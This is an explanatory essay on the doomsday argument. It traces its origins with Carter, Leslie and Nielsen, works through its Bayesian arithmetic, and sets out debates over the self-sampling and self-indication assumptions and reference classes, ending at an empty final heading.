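# The Doomsday Argument: Inferring Humanity's End from One's Birth Rank

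## What does the doomsday argument claim, and where did it come from?

The doomsday argument holds that each of us should treat our place in the order of human births as evidence about how many humans will ever live, and that this evidence favours a smaller total over a larger one. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie did most to develop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, that it usually meets with disbelief, though a few people find it obviously right.

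### Urns and birth ranks

Two urns in front of you look identical. One contains ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million. So if you started out thinking the left urn was equally likely to be either one, you should now be about 99.999% sure that it is the one with ten balls, a conclusion Bostrom offers to bet on in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996).

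Your prior probability for a hypothesis is how likely you judge it before you consider a piece of evidence, and your posterior probability is how likely you judge it afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. For the urns, prior odds of 1 to 1 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 100,000 give posterior odds of 100,000 to 1.

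The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people. Your birth rank is your place in the birth order of all humans who will ever live, about 117 billion on current estimates. Suppose humanity will end either early, after 200 billion people in all, or late, after 200 trillion. (Bostrom's chapter uses these totals, with an older estimate of 60 billion for the rank.) If you may treat your rank like a ball drawn from the urn, you are 1,000 times as likely to have exactly that rank if humanity ends early (one in 200 billion) as if it ends late (one in 200 trillion).

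If you start with even priors, the posterior probability of the early end is therefore 1000/1001, or 99.9%. If you start with a prior of 1% for the early end, your odds of 1 to 99 become 1,000 to 99, and the posterior is about 91%. This rise in the probability of a small human total is the doomsday shift. Any rank up to 200 billion produces the same shift, and so does knowing only that you are among the first 200 billion people, which is certain on the early end and has a chance of one in 1,000 on the late end.

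The calculation is hardly longer with more than two possible totals. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) describe it in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, although they go on to dispute its starting point. You rule out every total smaller than your birth rank, divide the prior probability of each remaining total N by N, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The doomsday argument contributes the division by N, without which you would only be ruling out totals that humanity has already passed.

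### Why a low rank counts as evidence

Bostrom uses a thought experiment from Leslie to argue that a birth rank of 117 billion can be informative even though, as many people first object, every particular rank is improbable. You are in an isolation chamber, you don't know your birth rank, and you think a small human total and a large one are equally likely. If you then learned that your rank was 5 trillion, you would know that the small total was false. But if some possible ranks would count against the small total, the others must count in its favour. Otherwise your opinion could only move towards the large total, and a bookmaker could take your money whatever happened.

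Nobody has ever sat in that chamber, and we all knew roughly when we were born before we heard of the argument. In 1996 Bostrom thought this hardly mattered, because what counts is whether you have taken your rank fully into account, whenever you learned it. By 2002 he was less sure. To persuade a doubter, one would have to describe a situation in which that person knows everything relevant about the dangers to humanity but doesn't know their own rank, and Bostrom's chapter leaves the search for such a situation unfinished.

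The likelihoods also need a defence, since we were not literally picked at random from all humans. Defenders of the argument rely on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption (SSA), that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. In the basic version of the argument, the reference class is all humans, past, present and future. Some critics reject this assumption. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), for instance, treats a person's birth rank as part of the description of who that person is, so the rank rules out totals smaller than itself but has no further bearing on the future. Others accept the likelihoods but hold that one's existence is already evidence for a large population (the self-indication assumption, or SIA), which would offset the argument's shift towards smaller totals.

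### A shift, with no date and no cause

Even someone who accepts every step so far can't forecast humanity's end from birth rank alone. The argument multiplies the odds of an early end by 1,000, but the prior odds have to come from elsewhere, such as estimates of the risk of war or disease. A person who began by giving the early end one chance in a million would finish at about one in a thousand, and could still reasonably expect a long future.

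How much the shift matters also depends on how the prior spreads over the possible totals. Kopf and colleagues consider a prior proportional to 1/N^s, up to some huge maximum. If s is above 2, vast totals are so improbable that the expected total is already near the number of people born so far, and birth rank adds little. If s is below 1, the expected total remains enormous even after the shift. The argument changes the expectation from a vast future to a fairly near end only if s is between 1 and 2.

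The hypotheses concern how many people will ever be born, which doesn't determine how many years humanity will last. If the early-end hypothesis is true, about 83 billion births are still to come. If world population levels out at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, figures Bostrom uses in his chapter, about 150 million people are born each year and the remaining births take some 550 years. With a steady population of one billion and the same lifespan, they would take more than 6,000 years. A birth rank also gives no information about what will end humanity. The argument raises the probability of an asteroid impact and of a long fall in the birth rate by the same factor if both lead to the same total number of births.

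### Carter, Leslie and Nielsen

The argument's origins are easy to get wrong because Carter did not publish it. Ćirković, in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* (2002), dates the idea to the early 1980s and says that Carter left it unpublished. Kopf and colleagues trace it to "largely unpublished lectures", but they cite a paper on a different subject that Carter published in 1983 in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*.

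In 1983 Carter argued that intelligent civilisations are probably rare. Evolution on Earth took some 4 billion years to produce us, a large part of the roughly 10 billion for which the Sun can support life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, the few observers who exist will be exceptions, and most of them will have arrived fairly late, as we did. As in the doomsday argument, Carter considered what an observer should expect to see, given that there has to be an observer. But *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, a later reconstruction, goes through the three worked examples in the 1983 paper, and none of them concerns the human future.

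According to Bostrom, Leslie heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler. Leslie published it in May 1989 in "Risking the World's End", an article in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society*. The same year, the physicist Holger Bech Nielsen published his own version in a long paper on particle physics in *Acta Physica Polonica*. Kopf and colleagues count Nielsen as an independent discoverer, but Bostrom suspects that Tipler may have influenced Nielsen too. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a related rule of his own for predicting how long things last.

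Tipler also seems to have given the argument its name, and Carter objected to the "doom" in it. His later statement of the argument, in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (2004), shows why. It starts from the principle that comparable individuals within our civilisation deserve comparable weight before we consider our own place in it. We are then unlikely to have been born exceptionally early in its history, so it is unlikely that far more people will be born after us. Carter saw two ways this could happen. A catastrophe, presumably man-made, could cut our numbers off fairly soon, or our numbers could decline gradually, perhaps under control. A gradual decline would have to begin even sooner but could last a relatively long time.

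In the paper, Carter also replies to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had attacked the argument in *Nature* in 1996. Carter took Dyson to be giving prior probability only to the position one actually occupies, so one's position could not count as evidence. He thought this drew an artificial distinction between oneself and other people who are plainly comparable. The 2026 treatment of birth rank as part of a person's identity is close to the view he criticised.

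### Leslie's *The End of the World*

Leslie's fullest treatment is the book *The End of the World* (1996). It opens with two chapters on threats to humanity, followed by one on how to judge the risks and one on why anyone should want human history to continue. Leslie then sets out the doomsday argument and tests it against objections, before a last chapter on the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear revenge. The survey of threats provides a prior probability of extinction, which the doomsday argument then raises.

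Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review by the engineer Ronald Bracewell, reproduces Leslie's long list of risks. The list begins with familiar dangers such as nuclear and biological war, the loss of the ozone layer and disease. It goes on to supernovas, nanotechnology, computers, an unwillingness to rear children, and physics experiments that might set off a change in the state of space that would destroy everything. Leslie even includes some philosophical doctrines, among them negative utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is to reduce suffering.

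Surprisingly, Leslie himself was inclined to put the chance that humanity avoids extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Bracewell complained that this only reported what Leslie felt inclined to say, when standard actuarial methods could have combined the separate risks year by year. The complaint is fair, and Leslie's figure did vary. In *The end is nigh*, a newspaper article published a few weeks before the book, Leslie (1996) wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and that the doomsday argument had led him to raise it to 40%.

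Going from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 13. The factor of 1,000 in the example above would have taken Leslie from 5% to 98%. Part of the gap may come from futures in between, since humanity could survive for six centuries and then die out before a vast number of people had been born. Leslie also had another reason for raising the probability less.

### If the outcome is still open

The number of balls in an urn is fixed before anyone draws one, but the total number of humans who will ever live may not be fixed yet. If the world is radically indeterministic, so that its present state does not determine its future, there may be no fact today about how long the human race will last. Leslie admitted that the lack of such a fact would weaken the argument, but he thought it would not destroy it.

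Leslie explained the point with dice. God creates a small room of people, as many as will have been born by the year 2150, and then throws two dice. Unless they land double six, God also fills a second room with ninety thousand times as many people. You find yourself in the small room. If you are certain that the dice are fair, the chance of a double six is one in thirty-six, and being in the small room cannot change it. If you suspect that someone has loaded the dice, being in the small room is some evidence that they favour double six, because you would expect to be there if they did. Leslie held that our situation is like the second case, since no one can be sure what humanity's chances of survival are.

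*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes these passages at length and argues that knowing the chances weakens the doomsday argument, whether or not the world is deterministic. On this reading, a low birth rank bears directly on theories about how often species like ours end early, and it bears on our own fate only through those theories.

The paper turns this into a calculation with the same two totals. A share x of human-like species end at 200 billion observers, and the rest reach 200 trillion. Observers who are among the first 200 billion of their own species make up 1/(1000 − 999x) of all observers. That fraction is one in 1,000 if no species ends early, about one in 500 if half do, and about one in 11 if 99% do. To find your posterior probability that humanity ends early, you multiply your prior belief in each value of x by this fraction, rescale the results so they total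 1, and use them as weights to average x.

In every row of the table below, the prior probability of an early end is one half. The rows differ only in how belief is spread over x. The four middle results come from the paper, and the first and last follow from the same formula.

| Prior belief about x | Posterior for an early end |
|---|---|
| Certain that x is one half | 0.50 |
| Most weight near the middle | 0.66 |
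| Equal weight on all values | 0.86 |
| No weight at one half, rising towards both ends | 0.95 |
| U-shaped, steepest at the very ends | 0.97 |
| Certain that x is either 0 or 1 | 0.999 |

The urn calculation is thus the extreme case in which all species like ours share a single, unknown fate. At the other extreme, we know that each species' fate is decided by a separate coin toss, and our birth rank gives us no information about ours. The paper's four distributions are only illustrations, but it suggests that Carter would have favoured one with most of its weight at the ends, because he took that approach in 1983 to the time intelligence needs to evolve. Late extinction would then keep a probability of perhaps a few per cent.

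The shift also has an upper limit. Someone who is sure that no more than 2% of such species end early can never reach a posterior above 2% this way, whereas the simple urn calculation would raise a prior of 1% to 91%. So the size of the shift depends heavily on how unsure we are about the prospects of species like ours in general, and we have very little evidence about those prospects.

Leslie's later writing moved in the same direction. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) presents a weaker form of the argument for a world that is probably indeterministic, and judges that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, Leslie (2008) allows that in such a world the argument may "prove unable to deliver a strongly pessimistic conclusion".

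## Are we a random draw from all humans, and who counts as one?

The doomsday calculation treats your birth rank like a ball drawn at random from an urn. Many of the argument's critics start by pointing out that no such draw took place.

### Numbered as they leave

William Eckhardt, in articles from 1993 and 1997, objected that nobody can choose at random from a group when many of its members have yet to be born. He proposed replacing the urn with a token machine, an example quoted in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (Franceschi, 2002). The machine pushes out numbered tokens in order, one a minute, and will stop after either 50 or 100. You learn nothing about when it will stop from seeing token 7, because that token comes out in the seventh minute either way.

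George Sowers made the same point with urns in 2002. This time the balls start blank. You take one out each minute, number it as it leaves, and stop after an arbitrary time. If the last ball is number 7, you know the urn held at least seven balls. That is true of both urns, so you have no reason to favour the small one. Sowers thought birth ranks work like this. Anyone born now will have a rank of about 117 billion, however long humanity lasts.

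In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replied that the result depends on when you stop counting. Suppose your boss is equally likely to interrupt you at any ball from the first to the last. The chance of an interruption at ball 7 is then one in ten for the small urn and one in a million for the large one, which restores the full shift toward the small urn. The shift disappears if the time of the interruption doesn't depend on the number of balls. So the experiment can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which kind of interruption our own place in history resembles.

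Sowers also treated "my rank is n" as equivalent to "at least n people will ever have lived". Bostrom pointed out that the two are not equivalent, because at least one person has lived but you are not the first. *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (2007), another reply to Sowers, reduces the experiment to a probability model that the philosopher Dennis Dieks had already developed. Since philosophers still disputed Dieks's refutation, the reply leaves the doomsday argument unresolved.

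Franceschi describes a machine that combines the two pictures. It draws a ball at random out of sight, then releases balls 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches the number it drew. From outside it looks like Sowers's procedure, but the last number is a random draw, so a low one is evidence for a small urn. A number can therefore depend on time and still be random. But Franceschi concedes that we have no evidence of a hidden draw behind human births.

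Bostrom's defence doesn't require an actual random draw, since the self-sampling assumption is a rule for reasoning and makes no claim about how people came to be born. *Doomsday* (2019) still rejects the rule, arguing that uniform sampling does not apply to people who come in a ranked order. Defenders of the rule have to support it with cases where it is plainly right even though no one was selected at random.

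### Emeralds and cells

In Leslie's best-known case of this kind, an experimenter plans to give an emerald to each of three people in one century and to each of 5,000 people in a later century. You receive an emerald and know the plan, but you don't know which century you are in. You should bet on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald does so, 5,000 people win and three lose.

This shows that people who live at different times can sometimes belong to one pool. But the emerald case differs from the doomsday argument in two ways. Both of its groups are certain to exist, whereas we are unsure whether the later humans will exist. The people with emeralds also don't know the date, while we do.

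Bostrom's reply to Sowers closes the first of these gaps with a thought experiment about a dungeon of 100 numbered cells. A machine tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one person in each of the first ten cells, and if heads, one in every cell. Nobody learns their cell number until the afternoon. In the morning, you should put your chance of being in the first ten cells at 10% if the coin landed heads and 100% if it landed tails. So if you learn in the afternoon that you are in cell 7, your probability for tails should apparently rise from 1/2 to 10/11.

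Now suppose the machine creates the people one at a time, a day apart, and kills each one before it makes the next. The cell number then depends on the date, as a birth rank does. Bostrom argues that this changes nothing, since the people know neither their date nor their cell. Someone who followed Sowers might have to be certain, before learning anything, of being in the first ten cells even if the coin had landed heads. That is hard to defend when 90 of the 100 people would be in other cells.

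In a refutation of the doomsday argument published in *Mind* in 1998, Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver argued that our genes fix our place in history. They said that your body has a nearly fixed position in the evolutionary order, and that your DNA could hardly have come before that of your ancestors. In his 1999 reply in the same journal, *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, Bostrom accepted this but denied that it mattered. Reading birth ranks off genomes would only give us another way to find them out, just as contact lenses already show that their wearer was probably born fairly late.

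In a case Bostrom borrowed from Leslie, a plan calls for three people of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex in another. You are a woman in the experiment, and you don't know which sex is in the larger group. You should bet that it is female, even though your genes would have made you female either way. If everyone reasons that way, 5,000 people are right and three are wrong. People who ignore their own sex will be right no more than half the time on average.

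### Would it have misled our ancestors?

Korb and Oliver also checked how often the argument would give correct predictions. They imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom predicts that the total will be no more than twice their birth rank. The first 499 are wrong and the other 501 are right, which is barely better than chance.

Bostrom answered that Korb and Oliver had chosen the boldest prediction that a believer would make at even odds, so it was bound to be right about as often as wrong. If each person instead predicts that the total will be at most three times their rank, 667 of the 1,000 people are right. At thirty times, 967 are right. Korb and Oliver correctly replied in 1999 that a larger population would make the advantage at even odds as small as one likes, but this doesn't affect the safer predictions.

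A related objection is that a Cro-Magnon who understood the argument would have expected the species to end long ago. Bostrom replied in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that any probabilistic method will mislead some people in unusual positions. If all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans ever to live, nine in ten will be right. But that success rate is for all humans who ever live, so it doesn't show how reliable the method is for people with ranks like ours, who exist whether history turns out short or long.

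Three more of the 1998 objections concern the arithmetic:

- Korb and Oliver thought that a sample of one is too small to change a reasonable opinion much. Bostrom replied that they had accepted the urn example, where a single ball all but settles the matter.
- They pointed out that someone who counted the minutes since first hearing of the argument would expect to die before finishing their article. Bostrom answered that the prior probability of dying in the next half hour is tiny and would stay small after the shift. We also know roughly how long other people live, and that knowledge cancels the shift.
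- They said that anyone who dislikes the predicted total can raise it by considering larger possible totals. Bostrom replied that this would be just as good an answer to any other warning of extinction. In their own example, every total up to 2,048 billion starts out equally likely, and a rank of 60 billion cuts the expected total from about 1,054 billion to 562 billion. (Bostrom gives the first figure as 994 billion, which is the expected number of births still to come.)

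Bostrom's case is stronger in these exchanges, but they only show that some poor objections to the argument fail. A more serious challenge is to justify the starting assumption that we had to be human at all.

### Could you have been a rock?

The economist Robin Hanson made this challenge in *Doomsday Example*, a message to a mailing list in August 1998. Hanson (1998) described three toy universes, each with four places and five times, which makes 20 slots. The first contains only rocks and monkeys. In the second, humans fill three slots and then everything dies. In the third, the same three human slots lead to a final period in which posthumans fill all four places.

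Hanson defines a state as a universe and the slot you occupy in it, and assigns all 60 states the same prior probability. Finding that you are human leaves six states, three in the universe where humans die out and three in the one where they expand. The two universes are therefore equally likely, and there is no doomsday shift. Someone who accepts SSA and counts humans and posthumans together would say that you were certain to be human if humans die out and had a three in seven chance if they expand, which makes the probability of extinction 70%.

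In *Re: Doomsday Example*, Bostrom objected to the word "I" in this prior because most of the slots hold rocks, and a rock isn't anyone. Hanson replied that the atoms in a person could have been part of a rock. Bostrom agreed, but said that those atoms would not then have been that person.

Bostrom then tried a counterexample, which Hanson quotes. Two worlds are equally probable beforehand. One contains a hundred humans, and the other contains a hundred humans and a million stones. Finding that you are human should leave them equally probable. Hanson replied that the equal prior over states gave this result too. It does, since each world has a hundred human states, but it requires the world with stones to start out 10,001 times as probable as the other, and Bostrom had stipulated that they started equal.

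*Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (Hanson 1998) judged the argument unpersuasive. Hanson's equal prior over states does block it, but it also favours populous worlds much as SIA does, because once you know you are human, a world with twice as many human slots has twice as many states left. Anyone who rejects SIA will therefore want a different reply to the doomsday argument.

### Who belongs in the class?

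In Hanson's toy universes, if posthumans don't count, you were certain to be human in both of the universes that have humans, so even SSA produces no shift. The choice of who counts also affects the Doomsday Argument itself. The table shows how the result changes with the reference class, using the earlier totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people and a prior of 1% for the early end. The numbers of hominids and altered descendants are only illustrations, and the row for people born since 1950 assumes 10 billion of them so far.

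| Who counts | Factor favouring the early end | Posterior for the early end |
|---|---|---|
| All humans | 1,000 | 91% |
| All humans and 100 billion earlier hominids | 667 | 87% |
| All humans and a trillion earlier hominids | 168 | 63% |
| Only people born since 1950 | 2,149 | 96% |
| Humans without altered descendants, if a late end includes a trillion unaltered people | 5 | 5% |
| Humans without altered descendants, if everyone after the first 200 billion is altered | 1 | 1% |

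Counting earlier hominids makes little difference to the argument unless there were a great many of them. Whether we count our descendants matters far more, because they make up almost everyone in the long future.

Leslie didn't think this was a serious problem. If you draw a ball from an urn containing balls of many colours, you can ask how many are red, or how many are between pink and purple. In the same way, Leslie wrote, you can count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence, or leave them out, depending on whose future you are asking about. Leslie also thought the choice hardly affected predictions for the next few centuries, since machines with human thought were unlikely to arrive in that time. Bostrom was already disputing that forecast in 2002.

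The reply doesn't cover the case in the table, where all six rows have the same two outcomes and the same prior but give different answers. Bostrom's example in *The Doomsday Argument* is the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that this group will die out exactly when humanity does, and you put the chance that this happens before 2100 at 25%. Counting all humans then gives you a different posterior from counting only those who know about Crick and Watson, and the two can't both be right.

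Leslie, following a suggestion of Carter's, proposed to avoid absurd results by adjusting the prior to suit the reference class. But the prior rests on ordinary evidence about war, disease and so on, which doesn't change when you choose a different class. Choosing a different class for each question is also unconvincing. People with haemophilia have no special reason to expect that gene therapy will soon eliminate the condition, even though this would make them more typical of all the haemophiliacs who ever live.

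### Adam, Eve and the gamma-ray bursts

The obvious way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to include every observer who ever lives. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom explored where that leads by imagining Adam and Eve as the only two people, who know that if Eve becomes pregnant they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry, because they would be extremely unlikely to be the first two people if billions followed, but certain to be if no one did. Even if the ordinary chance of pregnancy is about one half, SSA cuts it to less than one in a billion.

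Adam can use this to avoid hunting. He firmly intends that, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, he will have a child with Eve by a method that cannot fail. The ordinary chance of such a deer is one in 10,000. If a child would lead to two billion descendants, under SSA the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that the deer will appear.

Bostrom denies that this gives Adam magical powers. We know that many people came after Adam, so we should expect that no deer would have come. Adam doesn't know this, so he would be mistaken to expect a deer, but not irrational. His intention would be a sign of the deer, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain.

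Bostrom's UN++ case puts us in Adam's place. In 2100 an all-powerful world government learns that each of a series of nearby gamma-ray bursts has a 90% chance of happening. It resolves that, for each one that happens, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who ever live by some large factor. With one possible burst and a factor of 1,000, SSA lowers the chance of the burst from 90% to just under 1%. Bostrom adds that SSA makes it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever carry out such a plan, so it gives us no reason to expect strange coincidences now.

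These replies keep SSA from implying that thoughts can move deer or stop distant explosions, but they don't make the serpent's advice more plausible. Leslie rejected the advice, arguing that the world is indeterministic, but Bostrom thinks we can also judge SSA by what it would imply in a deterministic world. The serpent's reasoning is the doomsday argument applied when only two people have existed, and Bostrom finds its conclusion deeply counterintuitive.

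### Sampling moments instead of people

Bostrom's response begins with the observer-moment, a short stretch of one observer's experience. Under his strong self-sampling assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all the observer-moments in its reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, a man with no lasting memory spends two hours in one room and one hour in another. At any time, he should think he is twice as likely to be in the first room as in the second.

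Changing the unit from births to experience doesn't by itself weaken the doomsday argument. A forum post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, notes that a large share of the people before us died very young. So there is less past human experience than we would estimate from the number of births, which shortens the argument's forecast.

One person's observer-moments can now belong to different reference classes. In the dungeon, nobody knows which cell they are in during the morning, but everyone does by the afternoon. Bostrom's reply to Sowers puts the afternoon moments of people in the first ten cells in their own class, because these people know their cell but still don't know how the coin landed. There are ten such people whether it landed heads or tails, so the chance of being in cell 7 is one in ten either way, and the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

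This undercuts the argument from the isolation chamber, which treats learning your birth rank as the only change. When you learn it, you also lose the information that you are someone who doesn't know their rank. Bostrom holds that reasonable people can differ on whether this loss is relevant. Someone who keeps all the moments in one reference class will still get 10/11.

A reference class can be too narrow. The narrowest would contain only moments that you couldn't tell apart from your own, and Bostrom shows that it fails in a simple case. In one theory, two people have black beards and one has a white beard. In another, equally probable theory, the numbers are reversed. If you find that your beard is black, you should give the first theory a probability of 2/3. With the narrowest class you would stay at 1/2, since both theories imply that somebody sees a black beard. The same problem would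 arise in cosmology. In a large enough universe, a few deluded observers will see almost anything, so we could never count an observation against a theory that made it rare.

Bostrom thinks people can choose for themselves among the classes between the narrowest and the widest, as they can with ordinary priors. The doomsday argument works only if the class includes many observer-moments of people in the far future, who may have very different beliefs and concerns, and perhaps minds that run on different hardware. *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of the book, calls this a very strong assumption that nobody is obliged to accept. Bostrom judges the argument inconclusive, but thinks it has more force against a future full of people in states very like ours than against one full of altered descendants.

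With this freedom, two people can agree about every risk to humanity and every fact of history and still disagree about humanity's prospects because they use different reference classes, and no further evidence would settle the matter. Bostrom also allows that thinking about the doomsday argument may lead a reasonable person to adopt a narrower class. But choosing a class to avoid an unwelcome conclusion gives little reason to reject that conclusion.

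Switching reference classes can also lose a person money. In the morning, a person in the dungeon should be willing to pay $10 for a ticket that pays $11 if the coin landed tails, with a refund if their cell number turns out to be above 10. If they learn in the afternoon that they are in cell 7 and switch reference classes, they will value the ticket at $5.50. If they sell it back at that price, they lose $4.50 however the coin landed. Bostrom can reply that the two prices rest on different information, but the person could already predict the change in the morning.

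To limit this problem, Bostrom asks how much each use of observation selection depends on the choice of reference class. The conclusion that we are not deluded observers in a vast universe holds for almost any reasonable class, so he counts it as rigorous. The doomsday argument needs a much more specific class. Bostrom does not claim to have found the right one, and at the end of the book he says the problem may still conceal "deep enigmas".

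## Does the fact that one exists cancel the argument?

Some critics accept that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all humans, but they object to the argument's starting odds. You know that you exist before you consider your birth rank, and these critics count your existence as evidence that there are many people.

### Two shifts of equal size

According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, and rescale. In the running example, a late end means 1,000 times as many people as an early end. If your prior for the early end is 1%, its odds are 1 to 99, and taking your existence into account changes them to 1 to 99,000. Your birth rank then favours the early end by 1,000 to 1, which returns the odds to 1 to 99.

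The same thing happens with any number of possible totals. SIA multiplies the prior probability of each total N by N, and updating on birth rank divides it by N. This leaves the original prior, minus the totals humanity has already passed.

Neal (2006) shows in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the choice of reference class doesn't matter, so long as the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence. If you also count a trillion earlier hominids, for example, your existence favours the late end by only 168 to 1, but your rank favours the early end by the same ratio, so the two still cancel.

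The philosopher Dennis Dieks first made this reply in 1992, though Bostrom and Ćirković say in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that he did so "not very transparently". They credit Kopf, Krtouš and Page with first showing, in 1994, that the cancellation is exact. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have discovered it independently in 1999.

Kopf and colleagues explain the cancellation with two roads, one with 10 houses and the other with 1,000. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, it is 100 times as likely to be on the long road as on the short one. But if you then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end of its road, the two roads are equally likely, because each has exactly one seventh house.

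But both roads exist, whereas only one of the two human futures will happen. Leslie had already considered the reply and rejected it for a similar reason. In an ordinary lottery, the people without tickets exist too, so holding a ticket can be evidence that there were many tickets. Leslie thought it wrong to picture ourselves as "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", whose chances would have been better with more bodies.

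### Were you bound to exist?

The physicist Ken Olum tried to answer this objection in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000). He describes a large pool of volunteers, each waiting alone. An experimenter tosses a coin, randomly chooses ten volunteers if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. You are 100 times as likely to be chosen if the coin lands tails. If you then find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, heads and tails are again equally likely.

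Now suppose she had promised to include you whatever happened. You then learn nothing about the coin from taking part, and a low room number makes you 99% sure that it landed heads. The doomsday argument treats our existence like taking part in this second experiment. Olum objects that the experimenter couldn't make the same promise to everyone. Only ten people take part if the coin lands heads, so she could promise at most ten people a place. If it lands tails, the other 990 must have started with different information, but real people don't differ in this way.

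Someone who rejects SIA can answer that there was never a pool of people waiting to be born. Neal's Sailor's Child problem does not assume such a pool. A sailor regularly visits two ports, and a woman in each wants to have a child with him. He tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If he has only one, the mother will be the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, you know all this, and you don't have the guidebook.

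Your mother was certain to have a child if the sailor chose to have two, but had only a 50% chance if he chose to have one. She should therefore think it twice as likely that he had two, and so should you, since you have the same information. If you then learn that your port comes first in the guidebook, you would have been born whether he chose one child or two, so the odds are even again. This is a small-scale version of the cancellation in the Doomsday Argument.

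The sailor's case is convincing because your mother existed whether or not you were born, so she could treat your birth as ordinary evidence. But no one is obviously in her position when the question is how many observers will ever exist.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which they consider equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. As they prepare an experiment to decide between the two, a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely.

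Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories had roughly equal priors, but suggests that they might not. If a stranger asks for a dollar and promises you ten tomorrow, you will probably refuse, so you must think the chance of being paid is below 10%. You would also refuse if he promised ten million dollars, so you must then think the chance is below one in ten million. Perhaps a theory's prior probability should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would offset SIA's preference for the larger universe.

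Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists value simple assumptions and don't mind how much matter a theory implies. Cosmologists have no preference for small universes. The priors are also equal by stipulation, so using a different prior only changes the example.

They then describe a second case, in which two theories imply universes of the same size, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the crowded universe, and the experiment favors the sparse one. Although the result has only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, he gives the sparse universe a probability of about one in a million and takes the same bet again. Olum's prior doesn't help here because the universes are the same size. A prior that fell with the number of observers would help, but if it also applied to the number of humans, it would bring back the doomsday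 shift.

Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, agrees that the philosopher is being unreasonable but denies that SIA is to blame. Monton argues that people who don't know their birth rank can still use the doomsday argument if they know something about themselves that would be true of the same number of people on either hypothesis. Monton's example was being alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute on April 9, 2002. On this view, the doomsday argument can cancel the shift from SIA even though the philosopher doesn't know his rank among all observers.

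There was one such person whether humanity ends early or late. If you are that person, the chance that a random human would be you is one in 200 billion if humanity ends early and one in 200 trillion if it ends late. The usual shift toward the early end follows, and it would raise Monton's prior of 5% to 98%. The philosopher could use a fact like this to return to even odds between the two theories.

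This works only if both theories imply the same number of people with that description. Bostrom and Ćirković disagree with Monton, though they don't give a full reply. A much larger universe seems to offer more chances for a planet like Earth, and a person like Monton, to exist. If so, the description favours the larger universe, and the cancellation fails.

Neal offers a different defence, which adds an outside observer like the one in the sailor's case that humanity seemed to lack. Suppose that about a dozen intelligent beings, made of plasma and magnetic fields, live in every star. Astronomers have one theory in which planets like Earth can form anywhere in the galaxy, and another in which they can form only in a narrow region with, say, 1% of the stars. Nobody yet knows whether the Sun is in that region. When the beings in the Sun discover us, they should favour the first theory by 100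 to 1, just as if they had checked one star at random and found people there.

We could talk to these beings until we shared all their evidence, and it would be odd if we still disagreed. We would reach the same odds as they do if we used SIA, but we would stay at even odds if we didn't use it and included only people on planets in our reference class. The two groups could agree without SIA by including each other in their reference classes. But then the star-beings would first have to treat the fact that they aren't people on planets as evidence that such people are rare, which is the same kind of reasoning the doomsday argument uses.

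This is a good reply to the second case, where the theories differ on how densely observers are spread. Neal draws no clear conclusion about Bostrom's original case, where the theories differ on the size of the universe.

### What it costs to reject SIA

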